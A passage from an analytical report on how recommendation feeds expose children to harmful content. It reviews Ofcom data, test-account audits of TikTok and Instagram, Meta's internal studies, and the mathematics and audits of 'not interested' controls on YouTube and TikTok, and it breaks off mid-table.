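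These figures suggest that searching is not the main way children find harmful content. Some children may not want to admit to searching, but even if the true figure were several times higher, searching would still be a minor route. Searches and recommendations are not fully separate, however, because a search can change what the feed later shows. TikTok also displays search prompts beside the videos in its feed, so a teenager can move from feed to search without typing anything. The Molly Rose Foundation found that prompts on its test accounts often led to more extreme material.

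The figures are weaker evidence of how dangerous a feed is compared with other parts of an app. TikTok consists largely of its feed, and children who spend most of their time in a feed will see most of their harmful content there, even if an hour in the feed is no riskier than an hour in group chats. Comparisons between services have a similar problem, because TikTok heads the list partly due to the number of children who use it. Among children who had used each service recently, 60% recalled harmful content on TikTok and 61% on X, although only 14% of 11- to 17-year-olds used X.

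"Scrolling on their feed" also covers posts from friends, strangers' videos that were popular that day, and posts recommended because the child had paused on similar ones. Only the last group results from the feedback loop, and a survey can't identify it because the child doesn't know why a post appeared.

The most important gap in the evidence is how much harmful content children see. Ofcom says that its tracker does not distinguish one-off from persistent exposure, though it is considering this for future waves. Children recalled nearly five different types of harmful content on average, but this does not show how much they saw. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Children’s exposure to suicide, self-harm, depression and eating disorder content* (2025), which asked children about six platforms, found that some had seen such material repeatedly.

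The same gap limits what Ofcom's statutory report of October 2026 can show. According to EconoTimes, the share of children encountering harmful content did not change significantly in the first nine months of the new duties. Ofcom found no new evidence of a change in how severely the content affected children, who continued to report that it harmed their wellbeing. Ofcom identified personalised feeds as a common route to several types of harmful content, but did not establish that they kept the overall share level.

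The headline of William's (2026) Press Association story, *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*, goes further than this evidence. If platforms had halved the harmful posts in every child's feed from twenty a month to ten, the share of children exposed would not have changed, because every child would still have seen some. It is equally possible that nothing improved, or that the average child saw more.

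TikTok and YouTube responded to Ofcom's demand for safer feeds by saying that their feeds are already safe for children, according to Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026). Meta promised to extend Instagram's stricter content settings for teenagers to Facebook. Ofcom welcomed this but said it was too early to tell whether it would reduce harm.

### What test accounts receive

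Test-account audits examine the feedback loop more directly. Researchers open accounts with a set age, make them behave in a set way and record what the platform recommends. Because the researchers control the behaviour, they can see how it affects the recommendations. Three audits published in 2025 used quite different behaviour, so their results differ. The Molly Rose Foundation and Xue and colleagues carried out two of them, and Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes the third, which took place in France.

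| | Molly Rose Foundation | Amnesty International | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | UK | France | Italy |
| Platforms | Instagram and TikTok | TikTok | TikTok |
| Accounts | Registered to a 15-year-old girl | Three aged 13, run by hand, and 12 automated | Ten aged 13 and ten just over 18, all automated |
| Behaviour | Earlier engagement with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression | Engagement with mental health content | Passive scrolling |
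| Amount | 300 Instagram Reels and 342 TikToks | Several hours | 88 videos a day for four days |
| Main result | 97% of Reels and 96% of TikToks likely to be harmful | Suicidal themes on two hand-run accounts in about 45 minutes | Under 10% harmful for both age groups |

From November 2024 to March 2025, the Molly Rose Foundation collected posts under hashtags associated with suicide, self-harm and depression, which led the platforms to treat the accounts as interested in those subjects. In May and June, its researchers watched the recommended videos one after another and coded each one. They counted a video as likely to be harmful if it promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm, or referred to suicide methods. They also counted videos whose references to suicidal thoughts, self-harm or intense hopelessness could increase risk if a child watched many of them.

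Because the figures of 96% and 97% include that last category, they do not mean that almost every video was banned material. Many of the videos may have been harmful only in large numbers, which is how these accounts received them. The foundation also found that content promoting suicide or self-harm was about three times as likely to appear in TikTok's feed as among the most popular posts under the hashtags, and content referring to methods about eight times as likely. This may mean that the feed favoured such content, though moderators may simply have paid more attention to the popular posts.

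The foundation says it did not try to copy teenage behaviour and does not claim to show what a typical child with these interests would receive. The audit does establish that, shortly before the British duties took effect, neither platform effectively limited how much of this content it would recommend to an account registered to a 15-year-old. Even a limit of one video in five would have made the audit's result impossible.

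Particle News' *Amnesty France Files DSA Complaint Accusing TikTok of Steering Teens* reports that the feeds of three TikTok accounts Amnesty ran by hand became mostly about mental health within 15 to 20 minutes. Two of them received videos expressing suicidal thoughts in about 45 minutes. Amnesty International's statement accompanying the research, *France* (2025), reports that test accounts encountered videos romanticising suicide within three to four hours. The 12 automated accounts that Amnesty ran with the Algorithmic Transparency Institute also received more and more mental health content, but the effect was weaker.

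TikTok rejected the method, saying that it produced a predetermined outcome and that the platform provides age-appropriate experiences. The objection has some force for the hand-run accounts, because a researcher who hopes to find a rabbit hole may unintentionally linger on the darkest video available. Automated accounts leave less room for such choices, and their weaker results suggest that the human operators helped speed up the change. But the automated feeds moved in the same direction. And videos about suicide are still a concern if a 13-year-old can reach them through a predictable set of actions.

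The Italian accounts, by contrast, waited a random 10 to 20 seconds on each video, whatever it showed, so k in the earlier example was close to 1 and the loop had nothing to amplify. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then labelled the videos from their written descriptions. It marked 2.3% of videos as harmful on the median younger account and 3.4% on the median adult account. On two of the younger accounts, the shares were about 14% and 25%, although they followed the same script as the rest. When Xue and colleagues searched for terms related to harmful topics, the share was about 28% for both age groups.

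They concluded that TikTok's moderation might not differ much by age, but their own check casts doubt on this. Three Italian speakers watched a random sample of 100 videos, 50 from adult accounts and 50 from younger ones, with half of the sample coming from searches. They judged 41 to be harmful. At the model's rates, fewer than 20 would have been, so the model probably missed a lot of harmful videos. It also raised false alarms, since the reviewers agreed with only 59% of its harmful labels. The reviewers found 26 harmful videos from adult accounts but only 15 from younger ones, which suggests that TikTok was giving the younger accounts some protection. This evidence is also weak, because the sample is small and the reviewers often disagreed about borderline cases.

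Xue and colleagues cite another audit, by Eltaher and colleagues, which compared TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Accounts registered to 13-year-olds encountered harmful content more often and sooner than accounts registered to older users. It is therefore unclear whether registering a young age reduces exposure to harmful content, and the effect may vary with the platform and the month.

The gap between under 10% and 96% is what one would expect from a feed that follows behaviour, because one set of accounts showed no particular interest in anything and the other had shown a strong interest in suicide and depression. Neither audit can show how many children behave like the second set.

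### Research inside Meta

Only the platforms have records of what large numbers of real teenagers see, and they publish little of this data. The most useful public evidence is an internal Meta study that Reuters reported in October 2025. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then reviewed samples of what each teenager had seen on the app over three months.

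They looked for "eating disorder adjacent" content, meaning posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, openly judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram's rules did not ban these posts.

| Share of content seen | 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies | The other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder adjacent content | 10.5% | 3.3% |
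| Wider group of troubling content | 27% | 13.6% |

The wider group included content that Meta labels "mature themes", "risky behavior", "harm & cruelty" and "suffering". One example was a close-up of a woman's cut neck.

The study avoids the main weaknesses of the other evidence because it covers real teenagers instead of scripted accounts, and the researchers examined what appeared on the screen instead of relying on memory. It also comes closer to measuring how much harmful content each teenager sees. At the unhappier group's rate, a teenager who scrolls past 200 posts a day (an invented figure) would see about 21 eating disorder adjacent posts, compared with about seven at the lower rate. The published results give shares, not totals, so the real gap would be wider if the unhappier group also spent longer on Instagram. The average share across all the teenagers would be about 5%, which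 does not show how much more the unhappier group saw.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and improving its products. He added that since July 2025, Instagram had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed teenagers. That may be an improvement, but it is unclear how much it would change these results, since the tools were missing nearly all of the sensitive content.

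Jenny Radesky, a paediatrics professor at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its method robust. In her view, the study supports the idea that Instagram profiles psychologically vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. The data are consistent with this, but a model that predicts which posts will hold a girl's attention could produce the same pattern without identifying her as vulnerable or having any information about how she feels.

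Older internal research relied on what users said. The Wall Street Journal (2021) published findings from a March 2020 presentation at Facebook (now Meta), in which 32% of teenage girls reported that Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Because of that condition, the figure does not mean that Instagram made a third of all girls feel worse. Facebook replied, in notes on a related slide deck, that the results reflected participants' subjective perceptions and could not support causal claims.

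In another internal survey, from 2021, about 8% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to do so on the app. The figure comes from a deposition by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, according to a Reuters report in Shepparton News. Stone pointed out that a different figure from the same survey, on explicit images, came from users' answers and not from a review of posts. His point is fair, and it is a reason to give more weight to the later study, which did review posts.

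### Does the content cause the distress?

Meta's researchers stressed that their study could not show which came first, the posts or the teenagers' unhappiness with their bodies. The posts may have caused the unhappiness, or teenagers who were already unhappy may have sought such posts out or looked at them for longer, leading the feed to show them more. Another factor could also explain both. For instance, girls may see more fashion and fitness posts than boys and also worry more about their bodies, in which case the comparison would partly reflect the number of girls in each group.

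Evidence from outside the companies suggests that the content causes at least some of the distress. The Molly Rose Foundation cites a systematic review, which found that self-harm images online can have both harmful and protective effects, but that the harmful ones currently predominate. It also cites a study by Arendt and colleagues in which a third of participants had carried out the same or similar self-harm after seeing it on Instagram. But people who self-harm may be more likely to see and remember such posts, so this finding doesn't prove causation either. The foundation itself says that the strength of any causal link needs more research.

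The feedback loop is a concern whether the distress or the posts came first, though companies sometimes raise the problem of causation as if it were a complete defence. If distress leads teenagers to linger on distressing posts, a feed that learns from lingering will show the most such posts to the teenagers least able to cope with them. That would be a poor outcome even if the posts did not cause the original distress. There would be little to worry about if the posts had no effect at all on the teenagers who saw them, but none of the evidence suggests this.

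Meta could learn much more from an experiment that reduced eating-disorder-adjacent posts for a random half of the teenagers who see the most of them, left the other half's feeds unchanged, and asked both groups some weeks later how they felt about their bodies. Random assignment would account for both reverse causation and the difference between boys and girls. The ethical objections would be fairly mild, since the experiment would only remove posts that Meta's advisers already want it to limit.

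## What a system does when a user presses "not interested"

Pressing "not interested" is the most direct way for a user to interrupt the feedback loop that keeps supplying whatever holds their attention. The platform can then hide the video, find similar ones, lower their scores in that user's feed, and use the press to train its models. Platforms differ in how many of these steps they take, and each step can go wrong.

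### Hiding the video

The platform hides a video by adding it to a list of items to filter out of that user's feed. This should be simple, but De Toni and colleagues found that about 8% of the Kuaishou users they analysed received a video again after flagging it. These repeats were a tiny part of the log, and it is unclear whether a fault or an expiring filter caused them.

A filter that never expires also has a drawback. *CoNRec* (2026), which presents a system for predicting dislikes, notes that platforms typically remove a disliked item permanently, so the user never gets a chance to respond to it differently. Losing that information doesn't matter for a video about self-harm, but it matters more when the user pressed the button by accident. *Shape Your Feed* (2026), which describes a feed control that uses a language model, acknowledges that counts of dislikes and dismissals include unintentional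 ones.

### Deciding what counts as similar

Hiding one dieting video achieves little if the system can recommend a thousand others, so the platform needs a rule for which other videos pressing "not interested" should affect. The rule could cover everything by the same creator, which is easy to apply but leaves dieting videos by other creators unaffected. It could cover videos with the same sound, or with the same topic label if the labels are accurate.

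A more flexible option is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent items, like those that Hu and colleagues' system learned for television programmes. Training places items close together if they have similar content or if the same people tend to watch them. Real embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, but an invented example can use two. In this example, multiplying two items' lists entry by entry and adding the results gives their similarity.

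| Video | Embedding | Similarity to the dieting video |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme dieting | (0.9, 0.2) | – |
| Healthy recipe | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.78 |
| Football | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.27 |

Pressing "not interested" on a dieting video would barely affect football videos, but it would push down a healthy recipe video, because the same people watch dieting and recipe videos. It might also fail to push down a gym video that promotes starvation to a different audience.

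Many systems simplify the comparison by sorting similar items into clusters and treating everything in a cluster as the same, but two nearly identical videos can end up in different clusters. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta dealt with a related problem on Instagram, where users can view a list of their inferred interests in plain words and remove entries such as "Reality TV". In a randomised experiment, Meta kept its existing cluster-based filter and also lowered the rank of ordinary recommendations that were similar to a removed interest.

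Compared with the filter alone, the share of removed interests that reappeared in recommended videos was 11.8% lower on the same day, 21.8% lower at seven days and 24.0% lower at 28 days. Clusters alone had evidently let through many videos that matched removed interests. However, these are relative reductions, and Guo and colleagues do not report how often removed interests reappeared in either group. A 24% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 38% or from 5% to 3.8%.

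### An ambiguous target

Pressing "not interested" on a video doesn't identify what the user objects to, as removing "Reality TV" from a list does, and better embeddings can't fix that. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, describes a 36-year-old woman whose interests included food, babies and animals. The system recommended a food video, which seemed a safe choice, but it showed people barbecuing rabbits and she found it cruel. If the platform responded by suppressing food videos, it would remove something she liked and might leave other videos of animals suffering.

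Chen and colleagues collected about 1,000 cases from Tencent News in which users had explained why they disliked something. They sorted the reasons into three groups: negative events, vulgarity or conflicting values; dull content; and disturbing images. They then trained a system of three AI models. One infers a psychological profile from the user's details and viewing history, another analyses the video, and the third predicts whether the user will dislike it and why. On the live platform, average watch time rose by 6.2% and quick skips fell by 9.4%. This suggests that recommendations improved, but it does not show that the system identified people's reasons correctly.

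This method is awkward for young users because the platform interprets a dislike by inferring their values and sensitivities from what they watch, which is more intimate profiling than counting likes. A short menu of reasons under the button would be less sophisticated, but it would let a teenager decide what to disclose. It would also require another tap, and few people press the button at all. Chen and colleagues put explicit negative signals at roughly 0.3% of all interactions. At that rate, someone who watches 90 videos a day would press the button about twice a week.

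### Lowering the score

Once the system has decided what is similar, it has to make those videos lose. The usual way, as on X, is to give a predicted "not interested" press a penalty weight, w, in the weighted sum. In the earlier example, the football video scored 0.60 and the dieting video 0.84. Suppose that the predicted probability of a press is 0.01 for football and 0.03 for dieting:

- football = 0.60 − 0.01w
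- dieting = 0.84 − 0.03w

The two scores are equal when 0.24 = 0.02w, so the dieting video ranks below the football video only if w is greater than 12. If w is smaller, the system can correctly predict that the user is three times as likely to reject the dieting video as the football video and still rank the dieting video first.

After the user presses "not interested" on a dieting video, the prediction for similar videos rises to 0.20, so a weight of 2 is enough.

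| Video | Score without penalty | Score before the press (w = 2) | Score after the press (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Extreme dieting | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

Pressing "not interested" changes the prediction but leaves the weight the same. Much therefore depends on how far one press moves the prediction, and the rarity of presses makes it harder for one to have an effect. The probabilities in the example are high, given how rarely Kuaishou's users flagged anything. If the predictions before the press were ten times smaller, at 0.001 and 0.003, the weight would have to exceed 120.

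X has increased the penalty since August, changing its weight from −43.2 to −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December thread by Mick, who reads each release of the code with the help of an AI model. The weight on a like rose by a larger proportion, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty now equals about 79 likes, down from about 86.

### Google's "not-to-recommend" loss

Lowering scores at the ranking stage does not change the pool of candidates that the retrieval model gathers. If that model keeps picking dieting videos, the ranker has to keep lowering their scores. In 2023, retrieval models mostly learned from positive feedback alone. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Google trained a retrieval model on negative feedback as well, on a short-video platform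 with billions of users.

Their model was a sequential recommender, meaning that it reads a user's history in order and predicts what should come next. It summarises the history as a list of numbers, s, and each item y has an embedding, v. The probability of recommending item y is:

p(y | s) = exp(s·v_y) / Σ exp(s·v_y′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every item in the catalogue, so the probabilities add up to 1. (In practice, the model uses a sample during training because the catalogue is so large.) Ordinary training raises p for items the user responded to well. The team added a term for items the user disliked or skipped:

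loss = −Σ r log p(y | s) − Σ w log(1 − p(y | s))

The first sum covers positive examples and the second covers negative ones. Engineers choose their weights, r and w. If the model gives a disliked video a probability of 0.67, that video adds about 1.1 to the loss when w is 1. At a probability of 0.09, it adds only about 0.09. Training reduces the loss, so it lowers the probability the model gives to disliked videos.

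Giving disliked items a negative weight in the ordinary loss would also push p down, but a few dislikes could then destabilise the whole model. The logarithm of p falls without limit as p approaches zero, and its slope, 1/p, is already 1,000 when p is 0.001. With millions of items, most probabilities are far smaller than that. The slope of the new term is 1/(1 − p), which is close to 1 for an unlikely item.

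The team tested the change on live traffic. On the platform's home page, adding dislikes to both the user's history and the training objective reduced the dislike rate by 2.44% and repeated dislikes of the same creator by 9.60%, relative to a model that ignored dislikes. Adding them to the history alone reduced the dislike rate by 0.34%, which was not statistically significant, and deleting disliked videos from the history reduced it by 0.84%. Making both additions had smaller effects in the full-screen feed, where dislikes fell by 1.10% and repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 7.10%.

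A fall of about 2% is modest, although other parts of the system were already responding to dislikes in both groups. To isolate the retrieval model, Wang and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which a user went through 49 recommended items and watched the fiftieth for a long time. They compared outcomes with and without a dislike on the fiftieth item, measuring how many of the next recommendations came from the same content cluster or creator.

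| How the model used dislikes | Change in same-cluster recommendations | Change in same-creator recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | None | None |
| In the user's history only | −22.7% | −22.8% |
| In the history and as training labels | −60.8% | −64.1% |

This is close to the situation of a teenager who stares at a distressing video and then rejects it. A model trained only on what people like can detect a dislike in the user's history but respond to it only weakly. Training on dislikes made the response much stronger, but nearly 40% of the similar recommendations remained. The simulation covered only the next set of recommendations, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

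Wang and colleagues ran a separate experiment with skips. The platform's own measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.40%, and repeated skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%. The number of people active for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61%. The team counted this as another success, but for a platform used by children it is an ambiguous one at best.

Much of the later research has moved further towards inferring dislikes. Cheng and colleagues' method adds skips to the user's history. They left several earlier systems out of their comparison, partly because those systems were built mainly around explicit dislikes, which are so sparse. The *CoNRec* team argues that reversing a model of what people like won't reveal what they dislike, since a lack of positive feedback usually means indifference. Other researchers have tried to make explicit feedback richer. *Shape Your Feed* offers users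 suggested requests that fit what they are looking at. In a test lasting several months on adults in the United States and Canada, it reduced the rate of disliked posts by 2.74%, similar to Google's result three years earlier.

### Why the effect wears off

A press is one event in a history that grows by dozens of videos a day. Suppose a model keeps only the 50 most recent negative events and counts skips among them. If a user skips 45 videos a day, a press will drop out of that history in little more than a day. Models can also give old events less weight, which makes sense for someone who has lost interest in a football tournament but less so for someone recovering from an eating disorder.

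In the two-video example, with a weight of 2, the dieting video stays below the football video only while the predicted probability that the user will press "not interested" on it is above 0.13. If half of the increase from 0.03 to 0.20 wears off, the prediction drops to 0.115, and the dieting video scores 0.61 and returns to the top. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an outside audit of TikTok, found something similar. Explicit signals usually reduced a topic more than implicit ones did, but topics sometimes came back.

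Watch time can undo a press even if the penalty hasn't faded. If the user lingers on another dieting video and the expected share watched rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the dieting score becomes 0.04 + 0.95 − 0.40, or 0.59, which is again higher than football's. The formula gives the user's deliberate signal against the topic no priority over the involuntary signal in its favour. A designer could raise the penalty weight, but enough watching can outweigh any fixed penalty.

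Meta's system avoids this by storing the interests a user has removed separately from the interests it infers. Later inferences can't overwrite a removal, which stands until the user changes it. This seems clearly better than treating a refusal as one more input to the model, at least when someone has rejected a whole subject. When someone presses "not interested" on a single video, the platform would have to be sure what they were rejecting before making the refusal permanent.

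Guo and colleagues also provide some evidence of how often a system mistakes viewing for interest. They showed 393 users their inferred interests and collected 7,261 ratings, of which about 88.5% confirmed the interest. When users rejected an interest, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that they had viewed the content without being personally interested in it. This mistake affected roughly one in twenty of all the interests shown. That rate is low for an ordinary hobby, but an average over all interests can't show how often the system makes the same mistake about distressing content.

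### Promising a limit on unwanted videos

None of these methods guarantees a particular result, because a press only lowers some scores and the effect depends on everything else in the system. De Toni and colleagues wanted to guarantee a limit that the user could choose, such as no more than 5% unwanted videos. They adapted conformal risk control, a statistical method that chooses a threshold to keep the average rate of some error below a set limit.

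The error here is the fraction of videos in a recommended list that the user flags, which the researchers call the risk, R. The limit is α. Calibration means choosing the filter's threshold λ, the minimum score a video needs, from past data:

1. Set aside data on n recommended lists for which the flags are already known. The ranking model must not have trained on these data.
2. For each possible λ, work out which videos would have survived the filter, and average the risk over the n lists. Call this average R̂(λ).
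3. Choose the lowest λ for which n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra terms in the last step add a margin in case the next user fares worse than all the previous ones. With α at 0.05, the observed average can be at most about 4.9% for 999 lists, and must be zero for only 19. If the assumptions hold, the expected risk for a new list is at most α. The guarantee applies to any ranking model, however bad, because a worse model leads to a stricter threshold.

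One assumption is that the past lists and the new one are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order doesn't affect the statistics. A sudden trend or a change in a teenager's mood can violate this assumption. Another assumption is that there is a threshold strict enough to meet the limit.

The risk must also never rise as the threshold gets stricter. Removing videos can raise the risk when it is measured as the fraction of videos that are unwanted, although De Toni and colleagues argue that it can't. If one video in four is unwanted and the filter removes a harmless one, the unwanted share rises from 25% to 33%. In a footnote, they give a correction that assigns each threshold the highest risk found at that threshold or any stricter one.

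### The price in relevance

Filtering by the ranker's own score has a serious drawback because it can leave the user with an empty feed. In the two-video example, dieting scores 0.84 and football 0.60, so any threshold high enough to remove the dieting video also removes the football video. De Toni and colleagues prove that this can happen with certain kinds of data. A platform can instead filter by a different score, such as the predicted probability that the user will not flag the video.

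The researchers also proposed filling the gaps with videos the user had already watched and not flagged. A few of these might still be unwelcome, since people sometimes flag a video only the second time they see it. The method therefore accepts a replacement only if the user watched more than a fraction β of it the first time.

They tested both approaches on KuaiRand, the public dataset they used to analyse Kuaishou. The test used 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and more than three million interactions, with four scoring models and lists of 20 recommendations. They measured relevance by recall, the share of relevant videos that make it into the list, and by nDCG, which is also higher when the most relevant videos are near the top.

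| | Removing videos | Replacing them with ones already watched |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted share | Within the limit, often well below it | Within the limit, if the user had watched at least some of each replacement |
| nDCG | Fell sharply as the limit tightened | Fell less |
| Recall | Fell | Fell |
| Length of list | Shrank | Stayed closer to 20 |

The guarantee held for all four scoring models, except when the researchers allowed replacements that the user had not watched at all the first time. Raising β made the replacements safer but left fewer of them, so the lists became shorter again. At a limit of zero, the system had to remove or replace every video. A parent might want a limit of zero for suicide content, but this method can achieve it only by making no new recommendations.

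Unexpectedly, the two scoring models that used flags in training needed more replacements to meet the same limit than the two that did not. De Toni and colleagues suggest that there were too few flags for the models to learn much from.

### The user who never presses

The guarantee applies to the average across users. If 90 users out of 100 see no unwanted videos and half of what the other ten see is unwanted, the average is 5%, which meets a 5% limit. De Toni and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold affects groups differently. In their test, people who flagged a lot had a disproportionate influence on the threshold, which made it stricter than necessary for those who flagged little.

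Other people's flags would tighten the filter for a child who never presses the button, but the method cannot measure whether it is working for that child. A user who flags nothing has a measured risk of zero, whatever appears on the screen. De Toni and colleagues had already excluded such users, about 71% of the original sample. If a platform included them in the calibration data, their zeros would lower the average and the threshold could relax. The remaining 29% could then see an average of 17% unwanted videos while the overall figure stayed at 5%. Calibrating a separate threshold for each user, which the researchers suggest as an improvement, would leave users who never flag anything with almost no filter.

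The replacement method could be harmful in some cases. It treats a video as safe if the user watched enough of it and did not flag it. If a girl with an eating disorder watches dieting videos to the end without flagging them, the method would treat those videos in her history as "safe" replacements, and a stricter β would favour the ones she watched for longest.

De Toni and colleagues suggest that people who give little feedback could opt into flags shared by friends or a community they trust. This would help with content that most of the group dislikes, though a girl whose friends share her interest in extreme dieting would gain little.

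Platforms may do better to stop relying on the button for this purpose, because the mathematics also works with flags that don't come from users. A platform could ask trained reviewers to label a sample of what teenagers see, calibrate the threshold on those labels, and filter by a score that predicts harm. The limit would then apply to harmful videos whether or not anyone had objected to them. It would still be an average, so the platform would also need to check the worst individual feeds.

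## Whether negative-feedback controls work and whether children use them

How well the "not interested" button protects children depends on how much each press changes the feed and how often children press it. Outside researchers' estimates of how much the button reduces unwanted videos on YouTube and TikTok range from 11% to 88%. Ofcom has asked British children how often they use it.

### Mozilla's experiment on YouTube

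Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran the largest of these audits four years ago, from December 2021 to June 2022, using a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* explains that a random draw determined what the button did. Depending on the group, it sent YouTube a "dislike", a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel", a request to remove the video from the watch history or, in a control group, nothing. A sixth group did not get the button.

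The design is good because members of the control group also pressed the button to get rid of something. Any difference between their later recommendations and those of the other groups should therefore come from the signal, not from differences between people who press the button and people who don't.

The analysis covered 22,722 volunteers. About a third of those who had the button, 6,147 people, rejected at least one video, which is low for people who had installed an extension for this purpose.

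To identify which later recommendations counted as failures, Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended to the same person afterwards, which produced about 163 million usable pairs. Twenty-four research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs, and a machine-learning model estimated it for the rest. A pair counted as a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar under Mozilla's policy.

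Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations compared with the control group, while removal from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. These percentages come from the pairs that the assistants judged, most of which Mozilla had selected to cover a wide range of predicted similarity. Bad recommendations were much rarer in the data as a whole. Using the model, Mozilla estimated that they made up about 23 in every thousand pairs in the control group. If the same percentages applied there, "not interested" would reduce the 23 to about 20, and "don't recommend channel" to about 13.

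One participant removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. For three months, YouTube kept recommending videos in the same style, about people who swallowed silica gel, glow sticks or a snow globe. The cookie dough video itself came back within about two months.

Even "Don't recommend channel", the most specific instruction, sometimes failed. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, it cut the share of later recommendations that came from the rejected video's channel from about 0.4% in the control group to about 0.1%, when most people would expect zero. Mozilla could not rule out that some participants had gone back to the channel themselves, but doubted that this explained every case.

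The main weakness of the audit is that people other than the users decided which recommendations were unwanted. In one of Mozilla's examples, a user rejected a Fox News clip of the presenter Tucker Carlson discussing Justin Trudeau and was later recommended a clip of Carlson discussing transgender people. This was a bad recommendation if the user disliked Carlson, but perhaps not if they were tired of Canadian politics. Mozilla concedes that one press of a feedback button should not necessarily suppress a whole subject, and that what users watched afterwards may have justified some of the recommendations.

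YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez made a related objection, telling Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, the company also said it was hard to learn much from the report because it did not take into account how YouTube's systems work.

YouTube has a point, because Mozilla partly tested the buttons against a promise YouTube had not made. But users can hardly be expected to know what YouTube did promise. Mozilla suggested telling them, for example, that "don't recommend channel" will reliably reduce videos from that channel but that similar channels may still appear. The worry about echo chambers is reasonable for politics but much less so for children's safety, since a 13-year-old doesn't lose a viewpoint she needs when she stops seeing videos about starving herself.

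### Pressing the button forty times

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) audited the same four controls in August 2022 and found that "not interested" was the most effective rather than the least.

The researchers used 140 test accounts, all with a birth date in 1990, and 139 ran successfully. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left or the American political right. It then attempted one assigned action 40 times. For example, an account assigned to "not interested" loaded the homepage, pressed the button on the first video it found from a list of channels on its topic, and refreshed the page. If it found no such video, it only refreshed. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations at the start, after the viewing and after the 40 attempts.

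The viewing raised each topic's share of the homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%. Pressing "not interested" then cut that share by 88% on average. Alt-right videos fell from 18% of recommendations to none, and antitheist videos from 42% to 2%. Videos from the political left fell proportionally less, from 28% to 10%.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average cut in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
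|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Removal from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% on videos already watched, 30% on recommended ones |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

The percentages in the last column are based on small samples. Each combination of topic and control had five accounts with ten recommendations each, so 18% means nine of 50 videos. "Not interested" produced a statistically significant fall on all four topics, which is convincing, but I would not read much into the difference between 77% and 88%.

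None of the controls had a significant effect on the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays. Mozilla also found the controls less effective there than on the homepage. It suggested that YouTube can use the video someone is watching to predict what will engage them, and so gives less weight to their feedback.

### Why the two audits disagree

The audits agree fairly well on "don't recommend channel", at 43% and 49%. They disagree about the other controls, probably mainly because they differed in how often a control was pressed on the same subject. Mozilla's participants rejected 30,314 videos, about five for each person who rejected any, on whatever subjects they disliked. Liu and colleagues' accounts could press up to 40 times in succession on a single subject. One press is enough to block a channel because the block works more or less like a fixed rule, whereas "not interested"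 seems to adjust a prediction, which a single press may barely change.

Repetition would also explain the results for watch history. After an account has played 40 videos, deleting the most recent one 40 times erases almost all of YouTube's evidence of interest, whereas a user who deletes one video leaves the rest of that evidence in place.

The test accounts also stopped watching videos on the topic, whereas real people may not have. Liu and colleagues point out that Mozilla's participants could reject a video and then watch others like it, or use YouTube's own buttons alongside Mozilla's. If people in the control group used YouTube's buttons, their recommendations would have improved too, and the audit would underestimate the buttons' effect.

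Mozilla's result is therefore a better guide to what occasionally pressing a feedback button achieves in ordinary use, while Liu and colleagues' result shows what a very determined user could achieve. Most children are presumably closer to the occasional user.

Experienced users seem to agree with Mozilla's findings. Liu and colleagues also surveyed American adults, and those who had used the controls to remove unwanted recommendations rated "don't recommend channel" 4.1 out of 5 for effectiveness and "not interested" 3.4. However, about 44% of respondents had not known that "not interested" existed, and about 65% had not known about "don't recommend channel".

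Blocking channels is also less useful on some services than these scores imply. After Liu and colleagues' accounts had blocked channels, 16% to 24% of their homepage recommendations were still on the topic, and nearly all of those came from channels they had not blocked. Most videos in a TikTok feed come from accounts the user doesn't follow, so blocking one account leaves many others that can supply videos on the same topic.

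### What happens on TikTok

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, the TikTok audit of May 2026. Researchers at Northeastern University in Boston found a way to copy an account's history. They recorded the data sent to TikTok while they played videos on one account, then changed the data to look as though they came from a new account and sent them again. TikTok personalised the new account's feed as if the same videos had been watched on it. The researchers could therefore make several copies of one account, use each differently, and attribute any difference in the feeds to how the accounts were used.

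In the first test, researchers copied an account that had watched a lot of cooking videos and ran each copy for another 200 videos.

| What the copies did | Share of the feed about cooking |
|---|---|
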